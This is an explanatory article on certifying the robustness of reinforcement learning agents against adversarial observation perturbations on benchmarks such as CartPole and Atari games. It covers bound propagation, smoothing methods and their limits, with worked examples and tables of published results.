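# Measuring the certified robustness of reinforcement learning agents on control benchmarks

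## What does it mean to certify a reinforcement learning agent, and on which tasks is it done?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Most modern agents use a neural network to choose actions based on what they observe, and it is well documented that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can flip its output. Engineers have tried to harden agents by training them on such changes, but other researchers have then devised stronger attacks. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) argued in *CROP* for certification as a way to end this cycle. A certificate is a proved statement about an agent that holds for every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

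### The agent and its return

The simplest task in this literature is CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged on top of it from falling. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, and the simulator advances. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, a beginner's guide to the standard software, implements this loop in a few lines of code. The four numbers in a CartPole observation are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1.

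An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a CartPole episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version that Wu and colleagues used). The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which on CartPole equals the number of steps survived. The clean return is the average return with no attacker present. Many papers reduce later rewards by a discount factor, but Wu and colleagues set that factor to 1 when they certify returns, so all rewards count equally.

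The state is the true condition of the simulated world, and the observation is the version of it that reaches the agent. On CartPole both contain the same four numbers. In an Atari game such as Pong they differ, because a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so agents usually receive several frames at once.

A policy is the agent's rule for turning an observation into an action. Many agents base their policy on Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates one Q-value per action, and the agent takes the action with the highest. Suppose the pole leans right, and the network estimates a Q-value of 180 for pushing right and 150 for pushing left (invented figures). The agent then pushes right. To make it push left, an attacker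 has to feed the network an observation for which pushing left has the higher estimate.

### What the attacker may do

The usual attack changes what the agent observes but not the environment's true state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting. In state s, the attacker replaces the observation with a nearby one, ν(s). The agent chooses its action from ν(s), but the simulator computes the next state from the true s. The paper gives the example of a car with a slightly wrong GPS reading, which plans its route from the wrong position and hits a wall. On CartPole, the attacker might report that the pole leans slightly left when it really leans slightly right. The agent then pushes left, which tips the pole further right.

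Very small changes to its input can make an undefended agent fail. In the Atari game Pong, where the first player to score 21 goals wins, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary DQN won every game 21–0 without an attack, for a return of 21. When an attacker could shift each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, the return fell to −21.

An attacker with no limits could show the agent anything at all, so a certificate has to state a budget. Researchers measure the perturbation, meaning the difference between the true observation and the altered one, with a norm:

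- The l2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The l-infinity norm is the size of its largest single entry.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all its entries.
- The l0 norm counts the entries that are not zero.

A CartPole perturbation of (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) has an l2 norm of 0.05, an l-infinity norm of 0.04, an l1 norm of 0.07 and an l0 norm of 2. The choice of norm matters much more for images than for these four numbers. Shifting every pixel of an 84×84 frame by 1/255 gives an l-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an l2 norm of about 0.33. Under the same l2 limit, an attacker could instead change a single pixel by about a third of the full brightness range.

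Budgets also differ in what they cover. Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use a per-step budget: the attacker gets a fresh allowance at every time step, and can't save any of it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a total budget, a limit B on the combined l2 size of all the perturbations in an episode:

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

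Under a total budget, the attacker may use the whole allowance at one step, which is a realistic worry because some steps matter more than others. A wrong move does a Pong agent little harm while the ball is flying away from it, but can lose the point when the ball is about to reach its paddle. Kumar and colleagues' own test attack therefore acts only when it can induce an action with a much lower Q-value than the one the agent would otherwise take. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) also uses a total budget, for every lp norm with 1 ≤ p < ∞. A per-step figure should not be read as a total, since even a small allowance per step adds up over 200 steps.

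A certificate also depends on what the attacker knows during the episode. A non-adaptive attacker fixes the whole sequence of perturbations in advance, while an adaptive attacker chooses each one after watching the states and actions so far. This distinction determines whether the proof works for one large family of methods, which certify a smoothed policy that adds random Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. The agent's actions reveal information about that noise, and an adaptive attacker can use it to choose the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues show with a two-step example that the perturbed, noisy observations then no longer follow the simple Gaussian distribution on which the standard proof for image classifiers relies, so they prove a new version of the underlying lemma. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for one of their three methods, which adds noise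 across a whole episode, does not hold against adaptive attackers, though the guarantees for the other two do. Zhang and colleagues assume an intermediate attacker that responds to the current state but has no memory.

### Attack results and certificates

An agent's worst-case return is the lowest return an attacker could force within a given budget. Researchers usually can't compute it directly for a neural network on all but small tasks, so they bound it from above and below. Running an attack gives an upper bound, the attacked return, which is the average return under that particular attack. The worst case may be lower because a different attack might do more damage. The certified return is a proven lower bound that holds under every attack within the budget.

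certified return ≤ worst case ≤ attacked return

Suppose a CartPole agent has a clean return of 200, an attacked return of 140 and a certified return of 60 (invented figures again). Its worst-case return is known only to lie between 60 and 140. Researchers might narrow that range by finding a stronger attack, which would lower the 140, or a better proof, which would raise the 60. The certificate is tight if the two figures meet.

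Attack results on their own can make an agent look much more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained an undefended agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and got a clean return of about 3,168. Random noise within the budget reduced the return to 2,915, an established attack guided by the agent's own value estimates reduced it to 1,799, and their strongest attack reduced it to 734. Stopping at the established attack would have overstated the agent's robustness by more than a factor of two, and a still stronger attack might push the return below 734.

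Certificates can underestimate an agent's robustness. A bound can be correct but too low to be useful, such as a return of −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. When Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents, the agents earned far higher returns than the certificates guaranteed. The researchers could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. They give a good reason to suspect that the attack was at least partly responsible, because a smoothed agent acts on a single random draw of noise, and an attack that works on average may fail on the draw that occurs.

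Certificates based on random sampling also have a confidence level. Kumar and colleagues estimate theirs from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance of an unlucky sample, not the share of attacks that succeed.

### Why an episode is harder than an image

A proof about an image classifier covers one input and one output, and a wrong label doesn't affect later inputs. If a pole-balancing agent makes one wrong push at step 40, the pole's angle and the agent's observation are different at step 41. From then on, the agent may visit states that never came up in the clean run, and proofs about the clean run's states don't cover them.

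One response is to follow every branch. If n steps in an episode lack a certificate and m actions are possible at each, Zhang and colleagues note that every combination would have to be played out, which makes mⁿ trajectories (they mistakenly print nᵐ). In Bank Heist, another Atari game, their best agent had 98.4% of its actions certified as unchanged. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 steps would leave 16 steps uncertified. With two possible actions at each, that makes 65,536 trajectories, not counting any new uncertified steps along the branches.

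Varying starting states also limit what a certificate covers. CartPole draws each of the four numbers in its starting state at random between −0.05 and 0.05, and starting states vary in the other tasks too. Zhang and colleagues point out that even when they certify every action in an episode, the result covers only the starting states they tested. The same limit applies to the method of Wu and colleagues that searches through possible trajectories.

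### The benchmark tasks

Most of the tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a software library last updated in October 2022, or from its maintained successor, which *Gymnasium* (2024) describes. They are small by the standards of current AI. The table lists the tasks with the clearest dimensions, at the episode lengths used in certification experiments.

| Task | Observation | Actions | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
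| CartPole | 4 numbers | push left or right | up to 200 steps (500 in the newer version) |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 2 numbers: position, velocity | one number, the acceleration | up to 999 steps |
| Highway | 5×5 matrix: positions and velocities of nearby vehicles | 5: change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, idle | up to 30 steps |
| Pong, one round | 84×84 grey frames | discrete | about 100 steps |
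| Freeway | 84×84 grey frames | discrete | 250 steps |

In Mountain Car, the agent must get a car to the top of a hill. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* describes a version with three discrete actions, but Kumar and colleagues used the continuous version and changed its scoring. *Mountain Car Continuous* describes the standard reward as 100 for reaching the goal, minus a penalty for large actions. Kumar and colleagues removed the penalty and scored 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so their certified returns on this task are success probabilities.

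In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad using continuous readings, such as position and velocity, and a discrete set of actions. Li and colleagues use it alongside CartPole but rescale its rewards, so their figures are not ordinary Lunar Lander scores. Bank Heist and Pong, like the other Atari games, have image observations and discrete actions. The raw frames are 210×160 pixels in three colours, over 100,000 numbers each, and the 84×84 version still has 7,056. The walking robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo have much smaller observations, from 17 numbers for Walker2d to 111 for Ant and 376 for Humanoid, but continuous actions.

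Small choices in the task set-up can change what a certified score means. Kumar and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that randomly repeats the agent's previous action. They observe that without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence of moves and ignore the screen, which would make it trivially robust. Wu and colleagues used a version whose randomness the experimenter can fix completely. Their trajectory search takes so much computation that they run it on only 200 steps of the Atari games and the first 10 steps of Highway and CartPole, so a certified CartPole return of 10 can be a perfect score.

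### A single action or a whole return

Researchers certify two kinds of property on these tasks. One is the action certificate, which guarantees that the agent will choose the same action at a given step however an attacker changes the observation within a set budget. The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which this guarantee can be proved at that step, and the action certification rate is the share of steps at which it can be proved for the budget. This kind of certificate doesn't work for continuous actions, because almost any change to the observation changes the output slightly. Zhang and colleagues instead bound how far the action can move, but turning that into a bound on reward requires knowing how the simulated environment responds.

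A certified return covers the whole episode and may bound the mean return, a percentile or the minimum. If the agent's action is certified at every step, the return is certified too, because the same actions from the same start lead to the same return. Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their test episodes of Pong. A certified return can also hold when some actions change, such as when the agent makes a wrong move while the ball is flying away. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues thought such a bound was impossible to obtain for most tasks. By the following year Kumar and colleagues had computed certified returns by adding noise to observations, and Wu and colleagues had done so both with noise and by searching through the trajectories an attacker could cause.

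## How is a single action certified, and what does the number mean?

Researchers compute action certificates in two ways. Bound propagation passes a whole range of observations through the trained network without changing it. Smoothing first changes the agent by averaging its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation, then derives the certificate from a known property of Gaussian noise.

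### Passing a range of inputs through a network

Bound propagation replaces each number entering the network with a range, then computes a range for every later number, layer by layer, up to the Q-values. A small invented network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units shows the arithmetic. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

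h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

Q(right) = 1 + h₁ and Q(left) = 1 + h₂

For the observation (0.4, 0.2), the Q-values are 1.6 for right and 1.0 for left, so the agent pushes right. An attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs range over [0.3, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.3].
2. The first sum, x₁ + x₂, ranges over [0.4, 0.8]. The second, x₁ − 2x₂, is lowest at 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and highest at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
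3. The ReLU leaves the first range alone and cuts the second to [0, 0.3].
4. Q(right) lies in [1.4, 1.8] and Q(left) in [1.0, 1.3].

The certificate requires the chosen action's lowest Q-value to be higher than the highest Q-value of any other action. Here the chosen action's lowest value is 1.4 and the highest value for pushing left is 1.3, so no attacker with this budget can make the agent push left.

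With a budget of 0.14 the ranges become [1.32, 1.88] and [1.00, 1.42], and the test fails. The agent would still always push right, because Q(left) reaches 1.42 only if x₁ is 0.54, Q(right) falls to 1.32 only if x₁ is 0.26, and x₁ can't be both. An exact analysis of this small network shows that right stays ahead for every budget below 0.2, while the interval method can prove it only below 0.12. A failed test therefore means only that the method found no proof, not that an attack exists.

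Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, which rules out some of the impossible combinations. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes one that sorts ReLUs into three groups. If a unit's incoming range is all positive, the unit is active and passes its input through. If the range is all negative, the unit is inactive and outputs zero. If the range runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the unit is undecided, and the method bounds its output between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l).

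In the example with a budget of 0.14, the second unit's range is −0.42 to 0.42, so the slope is 0.5 and the upper line is 0.5(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.42). Subtracting that from the first unit gives

Q(right) − Q(left) ≥ 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.21

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.26 and x₂ = 0.06, where it equals 0.04. Since this is positive, the straight lines certify an action that the plain intervals could not. They certify it for budgets up to 0.15, while the true limit is 0.2.

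Computing exact bounds for a ReLU network is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for a robot that has to act in milliseconds. Approximate bounds take much less compute. Zhang and colleagues put the compute for plain intervals at about twice that of running the network, and for the tighter mixture they used at about three times.

### CARRL: acting on the worst case

An image classifier can flag a label as doubtful and stop there, but an agent has to act at every step, even when an action fails the test. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) proposed using the bounds to pick the action. Its method, CARRL, is an add-on for a trained DQN. The agent assumes that the true state lies within a chosen distance of its observation. It computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all those possible states, then takes the action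 with the highest lower bound.

Suppose action A has an estimated Q-value of 10 with bounds of 2 and 12, and action B has an estimate of 9 with bounds of 7 and 10 (invented figures). An ordinary DQN takes A because it has the higher estimate. CARRL takes B because its lower bound of 7 is higher than A's lower bound of 2.

Each input can have its own allowance, which matters when one input is an angle and another a speed, or when the agent knows some inputs exactly. For an attacker with an l-infinity budget, the lower bound is the value of the straight-line bound at the observation, minus the sum of each input's allowance times the line's absolute slope in that input.

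CARRL's certificate limits how much Q-value the agent can lose by not knowing the true state, but it doesn't prove that the action stays the same. This limit is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's. In the example, it is 12 − 7 = 5, so B's Q-value is at most 5 below that of the best action.

On CartPole, using a network with two layers of four units, Everett and colleagues found that an attack that shifted each input by 0.075 cut an ordinary DQN's return from 200 to 105. CARRL with an allowance of 0.1 restored it to 200. Larger allowances sharply reduced the return because the agent was guarding against states far from the real one. In a simulation of a robot crossing paths with a pedestrian, an agent with an allowance of 2.0 ran away and never reached its goal. Computing the bounds took 0.68 milliseconds per CartPole decision, compared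 with 0.24 for the plain network.

In the pedestrian task, the looseness of CARRL's bounds had little effect on its choices for allowances below 0.1, where a slower method with tighter bounds chose the same action more than 99% of the time. In Pong, the attacker could only move the ball down the screen by a few pixels, so Everett and colleagues ran the network on every possible ball position and needed no bounds. This method is exact, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can alter any pixel.

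The main objection to CARRL is that it bounds the network's own estimates, not the reward the agent will collect. Lütjens and colleagues assumed that training had made the network match the true optimal Q-values. The 2020 paper concedes that the match won't be exact and suggests assuming an error of at most α and widening every bound by that amount. This leaves CARRL's choice of action unchanged and adds 2α to the possible loss. But nobody knows α for a real network, and the paper calls guaranteed convergence a major open problem.

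Even perfect Q-values can overstate an agent's return under attack, because they assume the agent observes the true state from the next step onwards. If the attacker keeps interfering with its observations, the actual return can be far lower. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every state without an attacker and 0 with one.

### Training networks that pass the test

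Bound propagation usually proves nothing about an Atari agent trained in the ordinary way. Zhang and colleagues certified 0% of an ordinary DQN's actions in four games, under l-infinity perturbations of up to 1/255 of the brightness range. The 0% reflected real vulnerability rather than loose bounds, since actual attacks severely degraded the same agent's performance.

SA-DQN (SA stands for "state-adversarial") adds a penalty during training. For each state in a training batch, the penalty measures how far any rival action's Q-value could rise above the chosen action's under some allowed perturbation. Once the chosen action leads by a small fixed margin, widening the lead doesn't reduce the penalty further. One version of SA-DQN estimates the worst perturbation by running an attack. The other computes an upper bound with a convex relaxation, the family of methods that includes the straight-line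 bounds. After training, the same kind of bound certifies the action. If the upper bound on Q(rival) − Q(chosen) is zero or less for every rival, no allowed perturbation can change the action.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, objected that this treats every change of action as equally bad, even though swapping two actions with nearly the same Q-value does little harm. Their method, RADIAL, computes plain interval bounds on each action's Q-value. It penalizes overlap between the chosen action's range and each rival's, weighted by the difference between their ordinary Q-values. It also penalizes gaps smaller than half that difference.

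In the small network above, with a budget of 0.14, the ranges overlap by 1.42 − 1.32 = 0.10. The Q-values differ by 0.6, so the required gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.6 × (0.10 + 0.3) = 0.24. A rival action whose Q-value was only 0.01 lower would add less than 0.01 to the penalty, even if the ranges overlapped by 0.5.

The table gives the action certification rates, all at a budget of 1/255. The learning algorithm A3C trains the policy directly instead of through Q-values. The convex-relaxation version of SA-DQN appears twice because two papers measured it.

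| Game | Ordinary DQN | SA-DQN, attack version | SA-DQN, convex version (Zhang and colleagues) | SA-DQN, convex version (Oikarinen and colleagues) | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 89.4% | 75.5% |
| Freeway | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | not reported |
| Bank Heist | 0% | 0% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.1% | 71.8% |
| Road Runner | 0% | 0% | 47.5% | 60.2% | 99.4% | 92.3% |

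The column for the attack version of SA-DQN is all zeros, even though that agent kept a perfect return of 21 in Pong under the attack Zhang and colleagues ran. It may well be robust, but its training never made the bounds tight enough to prove it. A high rate reflects both how stable the agent is and how well its network suits the method of proof. The rate also varies between evaluations of nominally the same method, as the two Road Runner figures for SA-DQN show.

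The perturbation budget used for certification is also small. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked their agents at 3/255 and 5/255 but gave certification rates only for 1/255. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reports that SA-DQN and RADIAL both used a simpler version of the Atari games, in which the agent sees one frame instead of the usual stack of four.

Because the certificates cover only the states that came up in testing, Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling their method a "certified defense".

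### Smoothing the Q-values

Smoothing avoids the layer-by-layer arithmetic, and so works for a network of any size or design. The action-level version by Wu and colleagues, CROP-LoAct, replaces each Q-value with its average over noisy copies of the observation:

Q̃(s, a) = the average of Q(s + Δ, a), where Δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The agent averages over the noise and takes the action with the highest average, whereas the smoothed policy acts on a single noisy draw. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the observation, and the guarantee covers each step separately, so an attacker gains nothing by watching earlier steps.

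Averaging helps because a small shift in the observation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the averages can't jump. To make that exact, Wu and colleagues first rescale the smoothed Q-values to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values the network can output, Vmin and Vmax:

p = (Q̃ − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin)

They then apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is about 0.253. The key lemma states that a perturbation of l2 length r can change σΦ⁻¹(p) by at most r. An attacker can therefore lower the best action's score by r and raise the runner-up's by r, and the order holds as long as the gap between them is more than 2r. The certified radius is half the gap:

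r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ belongs to the best action and p₂ to the runner-up. If they are 0.6 and 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × 0.253, or about 0.013.

An l2 radius of 0.013 is very small for an image. Spread evenly over an 84×84 frame, it shifts each pixel by about 0.04 of one brightness level out of 255. Covering a 1/255 shift of every pixel, as the bound-propagation papers do, would take a radius of 0.33. With σ at 0.1, that would require rescaled Q-values of about 0.9995 and 0.0005, which seems unlikely in a game where one move seldom decides the result. At a radius of 0.013, neither certificate contains the other, because an l2 budget also lets the attacker put the whole change into one pixel.

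More noise makes the first factor in the formula larger, but it also brings the Q-values closer together. For example, if doubling σ to 0.2 lowered the best action's value from 0.6 to 0.55 while the runner-up stayed at 0.5, the radius would remain at 0.013. The best σ depends on the game and on how the agent was trained.

### Sampling error and the range of Q-values

CROP-LoAct cannot compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so it estimates the average from random samples and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. For m independent samples that all lie in a range of width R, the true average is below the sample average by more than t with probability at most exp(−2mt²/R²), and the same holds in the other direction. The method certifies the step only if the lower bound on the best action's average is higher than the upper bound on the runner-up's.

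With 10,000 samples and a 5% chance of error allowed in each bound (figures chosen for illustration), the margin t is 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale. The two values become 0.588 and 0.512, and the radius falls from 0.013 to just under 0.010. With only 100 samples, the margin is 0.12 and the bounds cross, so there is no certificate.

The formula assumes that every Q-network output lies between Vmin and Vmax. An image classifier's probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, but the range of a Q-network's outputs isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate it by running the network on a large set of valid states. They also clip every output to the estimated range before averaging, because a noisy observation could still produce a value outside it.

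Clipping the Q-values to the estimated range keeps the guarantee valid even if the estimate is inaccurate, because the clipped values always stay within that range. The certificate applies only to the agent that uses clipped Q-values, so the same network deployed without clipping is not certified.

A poor estimate of the output range loosens the certificate. Suppose the smoothed Q-values are 6 and 5 (again, invented numbers). With a range of 0 to 10 they rescale to 0.6 and 0.5, as before. With a range of −20 to 30 they rescale to 0.52 and 0.50, and the radius drops from 0.013 to 0.0025. Sampling error also grows in proportion to the range. A range that is too narrow can remove the difference between the actions. If the top of the range were 5 and the outputs for both actions were always 5 or more, clipping would make them equal, leaving no basis for choosing between the actions and nothing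 to certify.

### Which agents have the largest radii?

Wu and colleagues applied CROP-LoAct to agents from nine training methods: ordinary DQN, training with added Gaussian noise, two forms of adversarial training, both versions of SA-DQN, RADIAL, CARRL, and NoisyNet, which puts random noise in the network's weights. They report the certified radius at every time step and the certified ratio, which is the share of steps whose radius is at least r. The certified ratio gives the action certification rate for any budget r, whereas each rate in the table above is for one fixed budget.

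In Freeway, RADIAL had the largest radii at every noise level tested, up to a σ of 1.0. More noise increased the certified robustness of RADIAL and SA-DQN, but had almost no effect on the ordinary DQN or on agents trained on Gaussian noise or adversarial examples. Bound propagation had certified 100% of steps for SA-DQN and 99.8% for RADIAL on this game. When nearly every step passes at a single budget, the radii can still show a difference between two agents that the certification rate can't.

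The convex version of SA-DQN did best in Pong. Wu and colleagues suggest that the worst-case perturbation may be harder to optimize against in Pong, but this is a guess, since SA-DQN also trains against worst cases. Pong agents also tolerated much less noise. A σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods, and at σ = 0.02 the worked example's radius would be 0.0025.

The radii in Pong rose and fell in a regular cycle for every method. Wu and colleagues connect this cycle to the ball, and say the agent is confident when, for example, the ball is flying towards the paddle. In the formula, the radius grows with the gap between the Q-values, which are far apart when one move is clearly better than the others and close together while the ball is flying away. An average radius for Pong mixes these two situations, and a low radius often means that the choice of move hardly matters.

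*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents to maximize the radius and tests them on CartPole, Highway, Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. The certificates it reports for them, however, bound expected return rather than single actions.

### What continuous actions allow

For a robot whose action is a set of torques, Zhang and colleagues bound the action's movement by using a convex relaxation at each state s to compute a number U such that

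‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ ≤ U for every allowed observation ŝ

where π(s) is the action the network outputs. In SA-PPO, their version of the widely used algorithm PPO, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent draws its action, and the training penalty discourages that mean from moving. SA-DDPG does the same for DDPG, an algorithm that outputs one definite action. On five simulated control tasks, including the walking robots Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the bounds for SA-DDPG were a few times smaller than those for agents without the penalty.

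If the intended torque is 0.40 and U is 0.05, the attacker can only push it to between 0.35 and 0.45 (made-up numbers). The same small error may recur at later steps. Zhang and colleagues thought only the simplest tasks, such as balancing an inverted pendulum, might allow a bound on reward, and left the rest for future work.

One general theorem links the agent's actions to its return. Under it, an attacker can reduce the expected discounted return by at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause, at any state, in the agent's action probabilities. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 19,802. Since the discounted return can't exceed 100 in that case, the bound is informative only if the attacker can shift less than about 0.5% of the probability in every state.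 A DQN puts all its probability on one action, so the shift is either 0 or 100%, and the theorem helps only if the DQN's action is certified in every state. The theorem was mainly used to justify the training penalty.

### Stable actions and good returns

An agent can keep a good return while its actions change. In Pong, four of the six actions have no effect, as Everett and colleagues point out, so an attack that swaps one of these for another breaks the certificate without affecting the game. This may be one reason why RADIAL-DQN certified only 89.4% of its Pong actions and still won every game 21–0 under attack, even at 5/255. SA-DQN, with 100% certified at 1/255, fell to −19.75 at 5/255, but this doesn't contradict its certificate, which didn't cover the larger budget.

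An agent can also have stable actions and a poor return. A CartPole agent that always pushes right has an infinite certified radius at every step, but the pole falls over almost at once. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, a policy that takes the same action everywhere can't be fooled, and it earns the full 100 from two of the states but nothing from the third. A policy that chooses at random can't be fooled either, and it earns 50 from each state.

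Trained agents show a milder version of this. In Freeway, the convex SA-DQN had every action certified and a clean return of 30.0. RADIAL-DQN had slightly fewer actions certified and earned 33.2, while an ordinary DQN with no certified actions earned 33.9 without attacks.

Between those extremes, the rate doesn't measure how much damage the uncertified steps could do. On short stretches of Freeway, Oikarinen and colleagues found that it correlated less strongly with an exhaustive worst-case search than their proposed worst-case score did. That score assumes that the agent takes the lowest-valued action the bounds can't rule out. In Road Runner, SA-DQN had 60.2% of its actions certified and a return of 44,300 under their attack, but a worst-case score of 0. Although loose bounds may exaggerate what an attacker could do there, the 39.8% of steps without a certificate were enough to leave no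 useful guarantee on the return.

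## How does added noise give a lower bound on the return of a whole episode?

A proof built from certified actions fails if a few steps lack a certificate. Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead certifies the episode as a whole. It runs the agent many times with noise on its observations, counts how often the episode goes well, and computes how far an attacker could lower that count.

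### From a count of wins to a certificate

The smoothed policy draws fresh noise once at every step, which takes almost no extra computation. Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training so that the agent learns to act on noisy observations. Some of their agents take several recent frames as input. Each frame keeps the noise it received on arrival, and the attacker may alter it only then, on the assumption that an attacker can tamper with the agent's observations but not its memory.

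The theorem concerns any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as "the return is at least 100". Suppose the smoothed policy achieves that outcome with probability at least p when there is no attacker. Then under every attacker with total budget B, including adaptive ones, it still achieves it with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The formula converts p to a position on the normal curve, moves that position left by B/σ, and converts it back to a probability.

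Suppose an agent can only win or lose a game, and with σ = 0.2 it wins 9,700 of 10,000 noisy episodes (invented counts). The true win chance could be slightly below 97%, so the method uses a lower confidence bound on it. The Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact bound for proportions, gives about 0.967 at 95% confidence, and Φ⁻¹(0.967) is 1.84.

- With B = 0.2, the position moves left by 1, to 0.84, and the certified win chance is about 0.80.
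- With B = 0.4, it moves left by 2, to −0.16, and the certified win chance is about 0.44.

Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives an upper bound, which is useful for limiting how often accidents happen. If a noisy agent crashes in at most 1 episode in 1,000 without an attack, an attacker with B = σ can raise the crash rate to at most 18 in 1,000.

The theorem also covers continuous actions, random environments and observations that reveal only part of the state, because the proof treats the agent and the game together as one black box that produces an outcome.

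### Why the classifier proof fails

The same formula certifies image classifiers. The proof for images compares two Gaussian distributions of noisy inputs with the same spread, one centred on the clean image and the other on the altered image, at most B away. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, identifies the classifier that loses the most from such a shift. Its decision boundary is a plane at right angles to the line between the two centres, so the problem reduces to one dimension, which gives the formula.

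An adaptive attacker can change the shape of the cloud of noisy observations as well as shift it. For example, in an episode of two steps with one number in each observation, the attacker can leave the first observation alone and watch the agent. If the agent moves right, the noise was probably positive, and the attacker adds 0.2 to the second observation. If the agent moves left, the attacker subtracts 0.2. When the first noisy observation is plotted on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the right half of the cloud is 0.2 higher than in the clean cloud and the left half is 0.2 lower. No single shift of a Gaussian produces this cloud, so the classifier proof doesn't apply. The Neyman–Pearson lemma still holds, but the worst set of outcomes may now have a complicated shape whose probability is hard to compute.

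### Moving the whole budget to the first step

Kumar and colleagues solve this by showing that a very simple attacker can do at least as much damage in the worst case as any complicated one. They simplify the attacker in stages.

1. **Remove its randomness.** A randomizing attacker does the average damage of its possible choices, and at least one of those choices does as much damage as the average. Picking that one at every step gives an attacker whose perturbations depend only on what has happened so far.
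2. **Spend the whole budget.** If some budget remains at the last step, the attacker enlarges the last perturbation until nothing is left. This moves the centre of the noise further away, which can only lower the worst-case probability.
3. **Turn the last perturbation.** Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so the worst-case damage depends on a perturbation's length alone. The attacker can put all of the last perturbation into the first entry of the observation.
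4. **Merge the last two.** The last perturbation now has a fixed direction, and its length is whatever the earlier ones left over. Both are therefore settled before the agent draws its noise at the second-to-last step. With the earlier history held fixed, neither of the last two perturbations reacts to that noise, so together they are one plain shift of a Gaussian, as for an image. A single perturbation of the same combined length at the earlier step does equal damage. Perturbations of 0.12 and 0.16, for example, merge into one of √(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20.

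Repeating the merge from the end of the episode to the start leaves one perturbation of length B at the first step. An attacker limited to this perturbation has nothing to react to, so the calculation used for classifiers gives the formula.

The bound is the same for an attacker that reacts during the episode as for one that plans ahead. The first may do far more damage to a particular agent, but neither can push the probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). The budget must hold in every episode, however the noise falls, so the theorem doesn't cover an attacker that stays within B only on average. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) also covers perturbations that depend on the history of the run, using a result called adaptive Gaussian composition, and it too requires a budget that holds on every run.

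The first-step attacker is a proof device. In Pong, using the whole perturbation budget on the first frame would usually achieve nothing, and Kumar and colleagues point out that this attacker need not be the strongest in a given game.

### A tight bound that can still be far too low

The bound is tight because an attacker can reach it exactly in a one-step game. The agent takes the rewarded action if the first entry of its noisy observation is at most a cut-off, and otherwise takes an action that earns nothing. If the cut-off is 0.368 above the entry's true value and σ is 0.2, the agent earns the reward with probability Φ(1.84), about 0.967, when there is no attacker. An attacker who adds 0.2 to the entry narrows the gap to 0.168 and lowers the probability to Φ(0.84), about 0.80, as in the example above.

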